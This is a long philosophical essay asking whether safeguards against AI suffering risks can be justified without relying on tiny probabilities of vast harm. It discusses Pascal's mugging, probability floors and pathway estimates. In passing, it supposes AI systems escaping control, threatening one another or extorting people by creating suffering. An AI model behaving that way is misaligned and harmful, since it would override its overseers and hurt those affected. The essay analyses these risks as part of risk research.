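# Can measures against the worst AI outcomes be justified without relying on tiny probabilities of enormous harm?

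## The proposed measures and the charge of fanaticism

Most research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) tries to keep advanced systems under human control and to prevent human extinction. A smaller line of research deals with outcomes worse than extinction, in which an AI system, or a conflict between several, leads to suffering on an enormous scale. Researchers call the risk of such an outcome a suffering risk, or s-risk. *‘S-risks’*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing these risks. Their proposals include AI designs that do limited damage when control fails, safeguards against a system that pursues the reverse of its goal, and ways to keep conflicts between AI systems from escalating.

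Critics object that the case for such measures depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. *Which possible AI impacts should receive the most additional attention?* (Johnston, 2022) put its title question to an online forum. One reader proposed s-risks, because the suffering could be infinite in scope and its extreme badness makes up for a small probability. Another reader, Guy Raveh, agreed that concrete ways in which AI may cause great suffering deserve attention. But he pointed out that the scope cannot be infinite, since the universe holds a finite number of atoms and will eventually run down. He asked how the argument differed from Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a large enough promise seems to make it rational to hand one's wallet to an obvious liar, unless unaligned AIs would for some reason keep people alive in order to torture them, which he found implausible.

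### What the term s-risk covers

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the standard definition of s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". This threshold is so high that Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already occurred, even though people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, by DiGiovanni's figure. The suffering would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

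An s-risk is also different from an existential risk, which threatens to end intelligent life from Earth or to curtail its potential for good. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives an empty universe as an example of an existential catastrophe without an s-risk. A flourishing civilisation that runs on computer processes able to suffer would be an s-risk without extinction. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term hyperexistential risk for an AI outcome worse than everyone being quickly killed. This threshold doesn't depend on cosmic scale, so an AI that kept everyone now alive in lasting misery would cross it even if the misery never left Earth.

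Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an agential s-risk, somebody intends the harm. This could be a sadistic ruler, a group seeking revenge, or a party to a conflict that tries to make the other side yield by threatening the worst it can do. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, since the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat makes animals miserable. Similarly, an advanced AI might run vast numbers of simulations to learn how people behave, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer. A natural s-risk, such as wild animal suffering on many planets, arises without a powerful agent. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, and measures aimed at AI would do little to reduce them.

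Raveh's picture of an AI that keeps people alive for torture fits only the agential kind. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes scenarios in which an uncontrolled AI has no interest in suffering but builds worker machines or runs simulations to reach some other goal, and some of these turn out to be sentient. This answers part of the objection, because the argument no longer depends on an AI with a motive for torture. But it now depends on artificial minds that can suffer, a possibility DiGiovanni describes as philosophically controversial.

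### Three families of measure

A fail-safe measure aims to limit the suffering that results if control of an AI fails, though the designers may still lose control and people may still die. Gloor suggests, for instance, a simpler backup goal that takes over when the main goal does not meet certain safety criteria. One concern is a near miss, in which alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend) almost succeeds but the remaining error makes the outcome very bad. For example, an AI might fill space with human-like beings living in conditions its designers wrongly specified as good for them.

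The safeguards against reversal address sign flips, errors that make a system pursue the opposite of its intended objective. A complete description of what people value also implicitly describes what they would find most terrible, so one wrong sign in the code could make an AI given that description pursue the terrible outcome instead. Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that would seek such an outcome.

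Measures against escalation assume that AI systems may bargain, threaten and fight. Taylor writes in *Measurement Research Agenda* that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group devoted to s-risks from AI, is mainly concerned with suffering that AI systems create deliberately during a conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of how a conflict could start. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. Proposed remedies include surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something the threatened side's principal does not care about.

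### Expected value, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The expected value of an action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Expected value theory ranks actions by that sum. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, wrote a short dialogue to show where the theory can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay its contents many times over. Pascal refuses, because he thinks a very large repayment much less likely than a small one. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that the man has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), and he values the contents of the wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸). Pascal's expected gain, in happy days, is

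10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99

and he hands over the wallet.

Every quantity in this calculation is finite. An advocate who concedes to Raveh that the universe is finite therefore still faces the charge of fanaticism, because a large enough finite harm can also make up for a tiny probability. Yudkowsky (2007) had already used a finite threat in *Pascal's Mugging*, which gave the puzzle its name. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution, but he said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay.

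Fanaticism is the general view behind these cases. As Wilkinson defines it in *In defence of fanaticism*, for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any modest value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Expected value theory implies this as long as value has no ceiling, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than v/ε. In Pascal's case, v/ε is 10 quadrillion happy days, and the mugger offers a hundred times more. The definition depends only on differences in value between outcomes, so it covers a tiny chance of averting a huge harm as well as a tiny chance of a huge good.

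Philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism is a flaw, and some defend it. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. His own intuition is against funding the research, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications. People who reject it may have to let their ranking of two options depend on events in ancient Egypt that neither option affects, and they must often decline to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more. He also distrusts the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. If Wilkinson is right, calling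 the case for s-risk measures fanatical does not refute it.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, looks for a way to accept some long shots and refuse others. He imagines a shifty man who offers, for pocket change, to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, and a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would refuse the man but take the warlord's bet, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits what we know about weather, whereas the magic could work only if our best understanding of the world were badly wrong. On this proposal, how closely an s-risk resembles a mugging depends on how the suffering would come about as well as how probable it is.

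*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that the term "Pascal's mugging" has come to be used for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes, including arguments about unsafe AI. But the connection to AI risk has some basis, since Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, constructs a mugging out of research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

### Three premises that people run together

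The reader who proposed s-risks in Johnston's thread moved quickly from a small probability to an overriding priority. Three separate premises can support a move of that kind:

- Tiny probabilities count in full. A chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion gets exactly that fraction of the weight of a certainty, and never zero.
- Value has no upper limit. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad, whatever the amount.
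- Suffering outweighs other goods. Preventing it comes before creating happiness, or before most other aims.

Pascal's numbers show what each premise contributes. If he ignores any probability below one in a billion, the mugger's offer is worth nothing to him and he keeps his wallet. If he instead counts every probability but caps the value of any outcome at a million happy days (about 2,700 years), the offer is worth a ten-billionth of a day and he again keeps his wallet. Giving up the priority of suffering would not help him, because the mugger is offering happiness. That premise matters instead in the choice between preventing suffering and pursuing other large aims.

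People can hold any one of these premises without the others. A classical utilitarian may accept unlimited value and count tiny probabilities in full while weighing happiness and suffering on the same scale. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for torture may still refuse to act on one chance in a billion. But the premises interact. Another participant in the thread, MichaelStJules, observed that infinite stakes seem more likely to involve suffering than goods if one's ethics already gives suffering extra weight. An argument that appears to use only one of the premises can therefore rely on two.

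The advocates' texts do not all rely on the same premises. Yudkowsky argues that hyperexistential outcomes are so bad that "even very tiny probabilities" of them are worth avoiding. Taken alone, this is very close to the reasoning that critics call fanatical. But he also argues that such outcomes occupy a small region among possible AI designs, so designers can stay much further from them than from ordinary existential catastrophes. This second argument is about how easy the precaution is, and it does not require giving full weight to a tiny probability.

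Gloor writes that there is a broad consensus among moral views that avoiding vast suffering is an ethical priority, and that fail-safe measures are positive, or at worst "unobjectionable", from the standpoint of virtually all other value systems. But a person may find a measure unobjectionable and still see no reason to fund it, and Gloor addresses his argument primarily to people who already put the prevention of suffering first.

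In response to the charge of Pascal's mugging, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that ignoring extremely unlikely outcomes may be the only sane way to keep using expected values, but argues that s-risks are not that unlikely. It reasons that astronomical suffering could come about in many independent ways, and that the mechanisms behind them (cruelty, indifference, bad incentives) have caused mass suffering before. To its credit, this reply does not assume that tiny probabilities count in full. However, it does not estimate how likely s-risks are, and it concedes that nobody can calculate the precise probability.

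### The question and the test

The question is therefore whether anyone can justify a particular measure without relying on any of the three premises, which is narrower than whether s-risks matter. To test this, the person judging the measure gives no weight to any reduction in risk smaller than a stated level, called a probability floor. They also limit how much benefit any outcome can contribute and treat suffering as one serious harm among others. If the measure is still justified under these restrictions, the case for it does not depend on fanaticism. If it isn't, it may still be worth taking if Wilkinson is right, but its supporters then have to defend his view, or one of the other premises, openly.

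This question is also more modest than DiGiovanni's, because a measure can be worth taking without being anyone's top priority. DiGiovanni asks whether reducing s-risks should be among the top priorities of people who want to improve the long-term future, and his argument needs premises about the importance of future beings and the urgency of intense suffering.

In the simplest case, let p be the probability of the failure the measure addresses, r the share of that probability the measure removes, H the harm and C the cost. The measure is worth taking if p × r × H exceeds C, provided p × r is above the floor. Judging the measure therefore requires answering four questions.

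1. How likely is the failure? The answer depends heavily on what counts. 80,000 Hours thinks some future suffering on a large scale very likely, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself.

2. How much does the measure lower that chance? A measure that removes a thousandth of a one-in-a-thousand risk lowers it by one in a million, a level of risk against which, as *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* points out, people routinely take precautions.

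3. What does the harm count for under ordinary moral views, meaning views that many people hold and that demand neither unlimited concern for far-future populations nor priority for suffering over everything else? Almost everyone agrees that involuntary suffering is bad, other things being equal. That agreement does not settle how much anyone should give up to prevent it.

4. What does the measure cost? Money is a small part of the answer so far: the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a fundraising target of $400,000 for 2026. The larger worry is backfire, where a measure raises the risk it was meant to lower or raises another serious one. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives this as a reason to study suffering, extinction and the loss of future good together, alongside the opportunity costs. Gloor attaches a warning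 of the same sort to several of his own proposals: people who pursue them must make sure that they do not speed up AI development, either in general or in the approaches that are hardest to control.

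## Deciding which probability must not be tiny

An advocate can be right that the risk of a terrible AI outcome isn't tiny and still not answer the charge of fanaticism, because the critic may have a different number in mind. These disputes involve three quantities. The outcome probability is the chance that the bad outcome happens if nobody does anything more. The difference made by a programme is how much a whole body of work lowers that chance, such as ten years of research on a safeguard and its adoption by AI companies. The difference made by one person is how much of that reduction a single donor or researcher brings about.

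Invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose the outcome probability is 1%, and a programme would remove one hundredth of it. The programme then makes a difference of

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose a donor pays a thousandth of the programme's cost, and every dollar buys the same reduction. The donor makes a difference of

0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.

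The programme's probability is above a floor of one in a million, but the donor's is not. People can accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the case for the programme is fanatical.

The gap is at least as wide with estimates that philosophers use. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, compares what a donor could do with $10,000 to reduce several risks. Her figures concern human extinction or something equally bad, not s-risks specifically, and the AI figure is deliberately low. The programme figures for pandemics and asteroids below follow from her inputs.

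| Risk over the next 100 years | Outcome probability | Whole programme | $10,000 donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 (for $1 billion) | 1 in 10 billion |
| Extinction-level pandemic | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2.2 million (for $250 billion) | 1 in 50 trillion |
| Extinction by asteroid | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 300 billion (for $1.2 billion) | 1 in 33,000 trillion |

In the AI row, the probability of the outcome is ten million times the amount by which the donor changes it. An advocate who quotes the first number and a critic who quotes the second are addressing largely different questions.

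An outcome's probability isn't enough to determine whether a measure against it passes a probability floor. It does set a ceiling, since no measure can lower a probability below zero, so a measure against a one-in-a-trillion outcome fails any floor above that level. But a high outcome probability doesn't guarantee that anyone can change it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, illustrates this with two choices. In the first, a person can have a sure gain of 1 or a two-in-a-million chance of a million. In the second, the person already has a 49.9999% chance of the million and can either add a sure gain of 1 or raise that chance to 50.0001%. Although no outcome in the second choice is improbable, Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds it fanatical to take the long shot in the first will feel the same about raising the chance in the second. He regards voting and work on existential risk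 as choices of the second kind. A probability floor therefore has to apply to the difference made to an outcome's probability, though this leaves open whose difference should count.

### One-in-a-million risks in ordinary life

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that a probability of one in a million is too large to dismiss as Pascalian. Most of us consider it prudent to take precautions against risks of that size.

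Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. He puts the risk of an engine failure on a typical flight between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and thinks a failure that ends in a fatal crash happens on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still operate their aircraft so that they can reach an airport on the remaining engine. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan for one during take-off. Each precaution removes only part of an already very small risk, and a pilot who skipped the refresher training would probably come to no harm. But nobody thinks the diligent pilot has fallen for Pascal's mugging. Lewis says much the same of the engineers and inspectors who keep building collapses down to perhaps one per million structures per year.

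The probabilities are even lower in voting. Lewis cites estimates that put the chance of casting the deciding vote at roughly k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With 20 million voters, the chance is between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 2 million. Many people still think it reasonable to vote for the sake of everyone the result affects. His last example is planetary defence, where the chance of a "planet killer" asteroid strike is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per century.

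Lewis accepts that some of these efforts may be excessive, and that perhaps airlines should spend less on safety. But that would be because the benefits fall short of the costs, not because of a special rule against small probabilities. He leaves open what to do about probabilities far below one in a million, and he considers a chance of one in 10 billion reasonably Pascalian.

Kokotajlo (2018) reaches a related conclusion in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*. He finds it difficult to identify a general view on small probabilities that undermines the usual arguments for work on the long-term future without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He adds that it would be naive to say that extinction risk would still come above everything else if the chance of preventing extinction were only one in a quadrillion.

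This may not fully carry over to s-risks, because most of the examples involve repetition. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million risk per flight would mean several crashes a year, and a safety rule that covers every flight will almost certainly save lives. A safeguard against an AI catastrophe may be needed only once, or never.

Asteroid defence is the only one of Lewis's examples without this feature. According to Kosonen, astronomers are confident that they have found all asteroids at least 10 kilometres wide in at least 99% of the sky, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 150 million that one will hit the Earth in the next century. People are still looking for the rest, and if that is sensible, it can be sensible to act on risks far below one in a million, which is a problem for Lewis's argument. However, planetary defence also protects against smaller asteroids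 that could destroy a city, so public approval of it is weak evidence that people approve of acting on the smallest probabilities.

There is also a difference in cost. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a point made by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, that driving 500 miles or cycling 35 carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet it isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet. The essay replies that these precautions cost almost nothing, so taking them is closer to picking up a free lottery ticket from the ground than to redirecting a charitable budget. This seems right about seat belts. It works less well against airline safety, which is expensive, but that expense is justified mostly because the risk is repeated. Lewis's examples therefore show that a small probability is no reason to refuse a precaution outright, but they give weaker support to a large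 sacrifice for a single small chance that won't recur.

### One career and many similar acts

Devoting a career to one risk is a large sacrifice. Accepting Pascal's original wager also meant giving up a large share of one's life, and some people would find that demand Pascalian even if they gave the religion a 1% chance of being true. The same people may feel uneasy about spending forty years on a risk when they have a one-in-a-million chance of being the one who averts it. The worry applies equally to a young diplomat who hopes to prevent nuclear war, because the probability of war may be substantial but one career hardly changes it. Someone with this worry could reasonably prefer work that will probably do some good, or split their effort between long shots and safer bets.

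A common reply is that the same standard would make much of ordinary life fanatical. Buying one chicken fewer changes how many birds a farm raises only if it leads the shop to place a smaller order, and that order leads the farm to raise fewer birds. Attending one lecture will hardly ever decide whether a student gets a job, and one vote hardly ever decides an election. On this view, we should judge similar acts together, by what they achieve as a whole.

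But these examples differ in what they add together. The lectures all belong to one student, and attending all of them probably makes a difference to that student. The same is true of wearing a seat belt. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100. A driver who ignored risks below one in a million would never wear a seat belt if they considered each mile separately, but would wear one if they considered a 500-mile trip as a whole. The obvious remedy here is to choose a single policy for all one's driving.

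Adding up one person's acts doesn't help in the case of a career, because the one-in-a-million figure already covers forty years of work. By contrast, somebody who gives regularly to an effective health charity for forty years may well have a better than even chance of saving a life. The career is more like voting, where even a lifetime of votes will probably never swing an election, so defending it by adding up acts means including what *other people* do.

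Defenders ask why the boundary between persons should matter so much. They argue that a driver who wears a seat belt as a lifelong policy is already coordinating with future selves who will differ from the present one, and that coordinating with other people differs only in degree. A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives a good answer. A driver who talks himself out of wearing a seat belt today is likely to do it again tomorrow, so his reasoning now affects the total risk he runs. The typical individual has hardly any such influence over humanity's strategy on existential risk.

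Kosonen makes the most developed case for including other people's actions in the probability. She imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one requires a small sacrifice. If there were 50 million of them, each with an independent chance of 1 in 10 million, the probability that at least one would succeed is above 99%. But an operator who ignores chances below one in a million will count only the sacrifice and do nothing. If every operator reasons this way, the asteroid will almost certainly hit. Each operator will have chosen the better option by a standard they all accept, yet the joint result is a disaster by that same standard.

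To avoid this, Kosonen says, people who ignore small probabilities must consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She thinks spending $1 billion on AI safety meets this test, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference. If it is plausible to count the group's chance, she argues, ignoring small probabilities does not defeat the case for work on existential risk. If it is implausible, ignoring them leads to disasters like the one with the asteroid, and we should doubt that we ought to ignore them.

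A comment on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Kosonen's argument, disputes the move from one person's probability of making a difference to the group's. A utilitarian compares the options open to her. What a thousand people could achieve together isn't one of them, because she doesn't control the other 999, so it is unclear why the group's probability should guide her. Kosonen mentions several possible answers. One is to follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Another relies on evidential decision theory, which tells people to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, and which may therefore let a person's choice count as evidence of what similar people will choose. The commenter doesn't see why a utilitarian should follow a rule on the supposition that everybody else does. The evidential answer works only if her choice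 is correlated with the choices of others, and the commenter doubts that this adds enough unless one includes similar agents throughout a vast multiverse.

I think the asteroid case still shows how a floor creates the conflict between the individual and collective calculations. Without a floor, they agree, because a thousand differences of 1 in 10 million add up to 1 in 10,000. The floor rounds each of those thousand differences down to zero.

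Anyone who ignores probabilities below some floor therefore has to explain why a reduction in risk that is worth its total cost should become worthless when a thousand people split that cost.

Motives also affect which probability matters. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, hold that true benevolence is fundamentally a desire for the world to be better, which is not always the same as a desire to make a difference to it. Someone who wants fewer catastrophes has less reason to care about their personal chance of making the decisive contribution than someone who mainly wants to look back on a career that helped.

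### When grouping misleads

Grouping chances is safest when they are independent or the contributions add up. Suppose each of 8 billion people accepts a one-in-a-million risk of some agony to avoid a trivial inconvenience. If the risks are independent, about 8,000 people will suffer the agony. Harm to some people is therefore practically certain, even though each person's risk is tiny.

A large group may have no better chance than one person, however, if everyone's success depends on the same uncertain fact. Kosonen imagines an enormous number of people who all pay Pascal's mugger. Either the mugger has magical powers or he doesn't, so the chance that anyone gets the reward stays as small as it was for the first person. Some AI safety proposals could share this weakness. If a safeguard can work only if an assumption about future AI systems is true, and that assumption has a one-in-a-billion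 chance of being true, adding a thousand researchers cannot raise the programme's chance of making a difference above one in a billion.

A group can also be too broad. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests treating a $10 gift as part of a trillion-dollar effort by humanity to reduce existential risk. But the essay also describes an independent researcher whose work lowers the risk by 1 in 10²⁰, and favours giving that money to a near-term charity instead. The field's achievements don't count toward this researcher's project just because both are called "AI safety". The group should include only contributions that the measure needs, and a late donor to a well-funded programme may add much less than the average donor.

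Finally, there have to be other contributors. In Kosonen's asteroid case, an operator who is alone should not try. Her AI estimate assumes $1 billion in spending. Scaled down in proportion to the Center on Long-Term Risk's $400,000 target, the reduction of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 250 million. This scaling is crude, since early money in a neglected field may achieve more per dollar, but an advocate who quotes the effect of a billion-dollar programme should be able to say who will pay for it.

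Some groups make only a tiny difference even when every member contributes. In Kosonen's figures, the complete asteroid programme lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion, so the probability is still tiny when we consider the donors as a group.

### Choosing a unit and a floor

Anyone judging a proposal has to say whether they are measuring the difference made by the whole programme or by one contributor. The programme is the natural unit for a company deciding whether to build a safeguard into its own systems, or for a foundation that would fund a whole project. A small donor or a researcher choosing a career should consider the probability of making a difference at both levels, and should rely on the programme's only if the other contributors are likely to do their part and their contributions combine.

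They also have to choose a floor, and any floor is partly arbitrary. The past proposals Kosonen collects differ by a factor of about 200 billion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as something that won't happen. Monton considers the choice subjective within reason, and Kosonen agrees that rationality doesn't require any particular number.

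The quality of the evidence gives some guidance. Election models support the estimate for a single vote, and long observation supports those for asteroids, but a figure for an unprecedented AI outcome could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. One response is to require a higher minimum probability when the figure is a guess. Lewis prefers to lower the estimate itself and then use the result without further adjustment. Either is defensible, but doing both penalises the same uncertainty twice.

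One in a million is a convenient starting point because Lewis's examples make it hard to call larger differences Pascalian. A judge should also try other floors. The verdicts for the invented programme described at the start are as follows.

| Floor | Programme (1 in 10,000) | Donor (1 in 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Counts, with no margin | Ignored |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | Counts | Ignored |
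| 1 in a million | Counts | Ignored |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Counts | Counts |

If the outcome probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, the programme would make a difference of 1 in 100,000, which fails Buffon's floor and only just passes Condorcet's. A person's share of the programme also matters. If 50 researchers carried out the original programme in equal shares, each would make a difference of 1 in 500,000 and pass the one-in-a-million floor that the donor fails.

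## Estimating how likely the worst outcomes are

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an s-risk is, and that probability limits how much any safeguard can achieve. Advocates mostly argue that the probability is too large to ignore, but don't say how large it is. The few people who have published numbers were estimating different things.

Much of the disagreement about how likely the worst outcomes are comes from how they are defined. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, distinguish two kinds of future. In the first, a fraction of an enormous population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history combined. In the second, miserable lives outnumber happy ones. The first kind can still be good overall. In an extreme example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an event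 that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones counts as an s-risk, although only about one being in 10 billion is unhappy.

Sotala and Gloor describe s-risks as comparable in probability to extinction, whereas 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they may be about different outcomes. Neither includes a number, and the wording allows a wide range of probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a rough figure of 3% for extinction from AI this century, taken from a forecasting tournament. If the chance of extinction is 3%, "much less likely" could mean 1 in 300 or 1 in 3 million. If a programme removed a hundredth of the risk, the reduction would be above a one-in-a-million floor in the first case and far below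 it in the second.

### Reasons to think the chance isn't negligible

The Center for Reducing Suffering gives four reasons. Two are the many separate pathways and the historical precedents already mentioned. The others are that technology keeps extending what people can do and that the number of beings who could suffer may grow enormously. Sotala and Gloor make overlapping arguments, as does 80,000 Hours.

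The historical argument is partly a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reasoned in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space could probably also make its members' lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor answer that having an ability doesn't guarantee using it. When they wrote, 795 million people went hungry while a third of all food was wasted. Better ships made possible a transatlantic trade that sent close to 12 million Africans into slavery. People have also enjoyed cruelty for its own sake, as Roman crowds did at gladiator fights.

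These examples show that a capable society may tolerate enormous suffering when it is useful or entertaining, but they are weaker evidence that future societies will need suffering to get what they want. Sotala and Gloor discuss a view they attribute to West, that people are "not evil, just lazy". Cheaper meat grown from cells could therefore end factory farming, just as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. But West also accepts that the search for efficiency could cause new suffering, for example in game worlds full of sentient characters.

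The argument from technology also covers possibilities nobody has thought of yet. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that a century ago, people could not even have imagined how to produce suffering on a cosmic scale. This is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but we can't use it to tell whether the probability is 1% or one in a million.

Unlike the other reasons, a larger population mainly makes a given failure worse. It also makes an s-risk more likely, but only because the definition of an s-risk includes a threshold. In a large enough civilisation, misery among a tiny fraction of its members is enough to cross that threshold.

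### What many pathways add up to

The argument from separate pathways is the only one of the four that anyone can put into a formula. If several pathways are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If ten independent pathways each have a 0.1% chance of leading to one of the worst outcomes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that people tend to misjudge such cases. It cites research by Bar-Hillel and Neter, who found that people may think one particular event is more likely to happen than at least one event from a group that includes it, even though this can't be true.

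The result depends on how the pathways are related. In the table, all the inputs are invented.

| Ten pathways | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% each, independent | 0.996% |
| 0.1% each, all requiring a condition that has a 10% chance of holding | 0.956% |
| 0.1% each, all requiring a condition that has a 0.2% chance of holding | 0.2% |
| 0.1% each, all occurring together or not at all | 0.1% |
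| One in a billion each, independent | 1 in 100 million |

In the second and third rows, the pathways are independent of each other once the shared condition holds. A shared condition isn't always a serious problem for the argument, because the total hardly changes if the condition is fairly likely and each pathway remains unlikely even when it holds. But if the condition is very improbable, the total can't exceed the condition's probability, however many pathways the advocate lists.

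The Center for Reducing Suffering claims that its pathways don't all depend on the same assumptions. Even if digital minds were impossible, it says, industrial animal farming and authoritarian control could still cause astronomical suffering. That's right, but the pathways in which AI systems build suffering workers, simulate people or fill games with sentient victims all require artificial minds that can suffer. Nearly every pathway also requires a civilisation that either spreads beyond Earth or creates minds in vast numbers, since otherwise the suffering wouldn't reach a cosmic scale. A careful estimate would assign a probability to each of these conditions before adding up the pathways.

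The last row of the table shows that a long list of pathways still gives a small total if each pathway is extremely unlikely. A thousand independent pathways at one in a billion each add up to only about one in a million. Dividing a pathway into finer versions doesn't add risk. If somebody splits "an AI runs cruel simulations" into five kinds of simulation and gives each the probability the whole used to have, the estimated total rises fivefold although the actual risk is the same.

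The argument is also weaker when it is used to support a particular measure. If ten pathways each have a 0.1% chance of leading to an s-risk, the overall chance may be about 1%, but a safeguard that blocks only one of them addresses a 0.1% risk.

### The objection that things must go wrong in specific ways

Critics have a good reason to think the worst outcomes are unlikely. 80,000 Hours notes that most agents pursue happiness and avoid suffering, which may keep s-risks rare. DiGiovanni accepts that the incentives of most intelligent agents, and the lack of direct evidence for s-risks, are general reasons to think them very improbable. He also points out that most goals an AI could have are indifferent to suffering, so a random failure of alignment probably wouldn't produce an AI that aims to increase it.

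Gloor concedes much of this. He thinks extremely good outcomes are much more likely than extremely bad ones, because a future civilisation would bring about the good ones on purpose, while the bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He adds that it is reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely. This seems a fair limit on the objection, because a good future is also a specific target. Sotala and Gloor give examples of undertakings, such as domesticating an animal, that fail if any one of many factors goes wrong.

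The objection is strongest against scenarios in which somebody maximises suffering, but suffering could also be a by-product that nobody aims at. Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since evolution arrived at it, so an AI that builds many workers might give them something like pain for efficiency. Bostrom makes a related point about a future economy of digital workers, where anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument depends on economic pressure favouring well-being.

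Even suffering that an AI causes as a by-product requires several things to happen together. Suppose there are four: an uncontrolled AI gains power, it creates detailed minds for its own purposes, those minds can suffer, and this happens on a cosmic scale. If each step has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 30% chance, it is about 1 in 120. Few people could say with confidence which set of estimates is better, yet the results differ by a factor of 81.

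Sotala and Gloor report a different argument from Carl Shulman, who imagines civilisations that devote some resources to producing as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. Even a weak preference for kindness could then make happiness outweigh suffering overall. This is a reason to doubt that suffering will predominate, but a future with more happiness than suffering could still contain a great deal of suffering. Sotala and Gloor think the possibility of producing suffering so efficiently makes astronomical amounts of it more likely, because somebody could create it to extort people who care about preventing it.

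### The numbers people have published

In *How likely are s-risks*, a forum reader asked for published probabilities. The reply offered arguments and suggested reading but no number, and said that the field had no consensus.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. The figure is his own judgement, based on comparing ways colonisation could prevent suffering with ways it could add to it. He assumes that colonisation happens. He also leaves out happiness, so a future could fall within his 70% and still be excellent overall.

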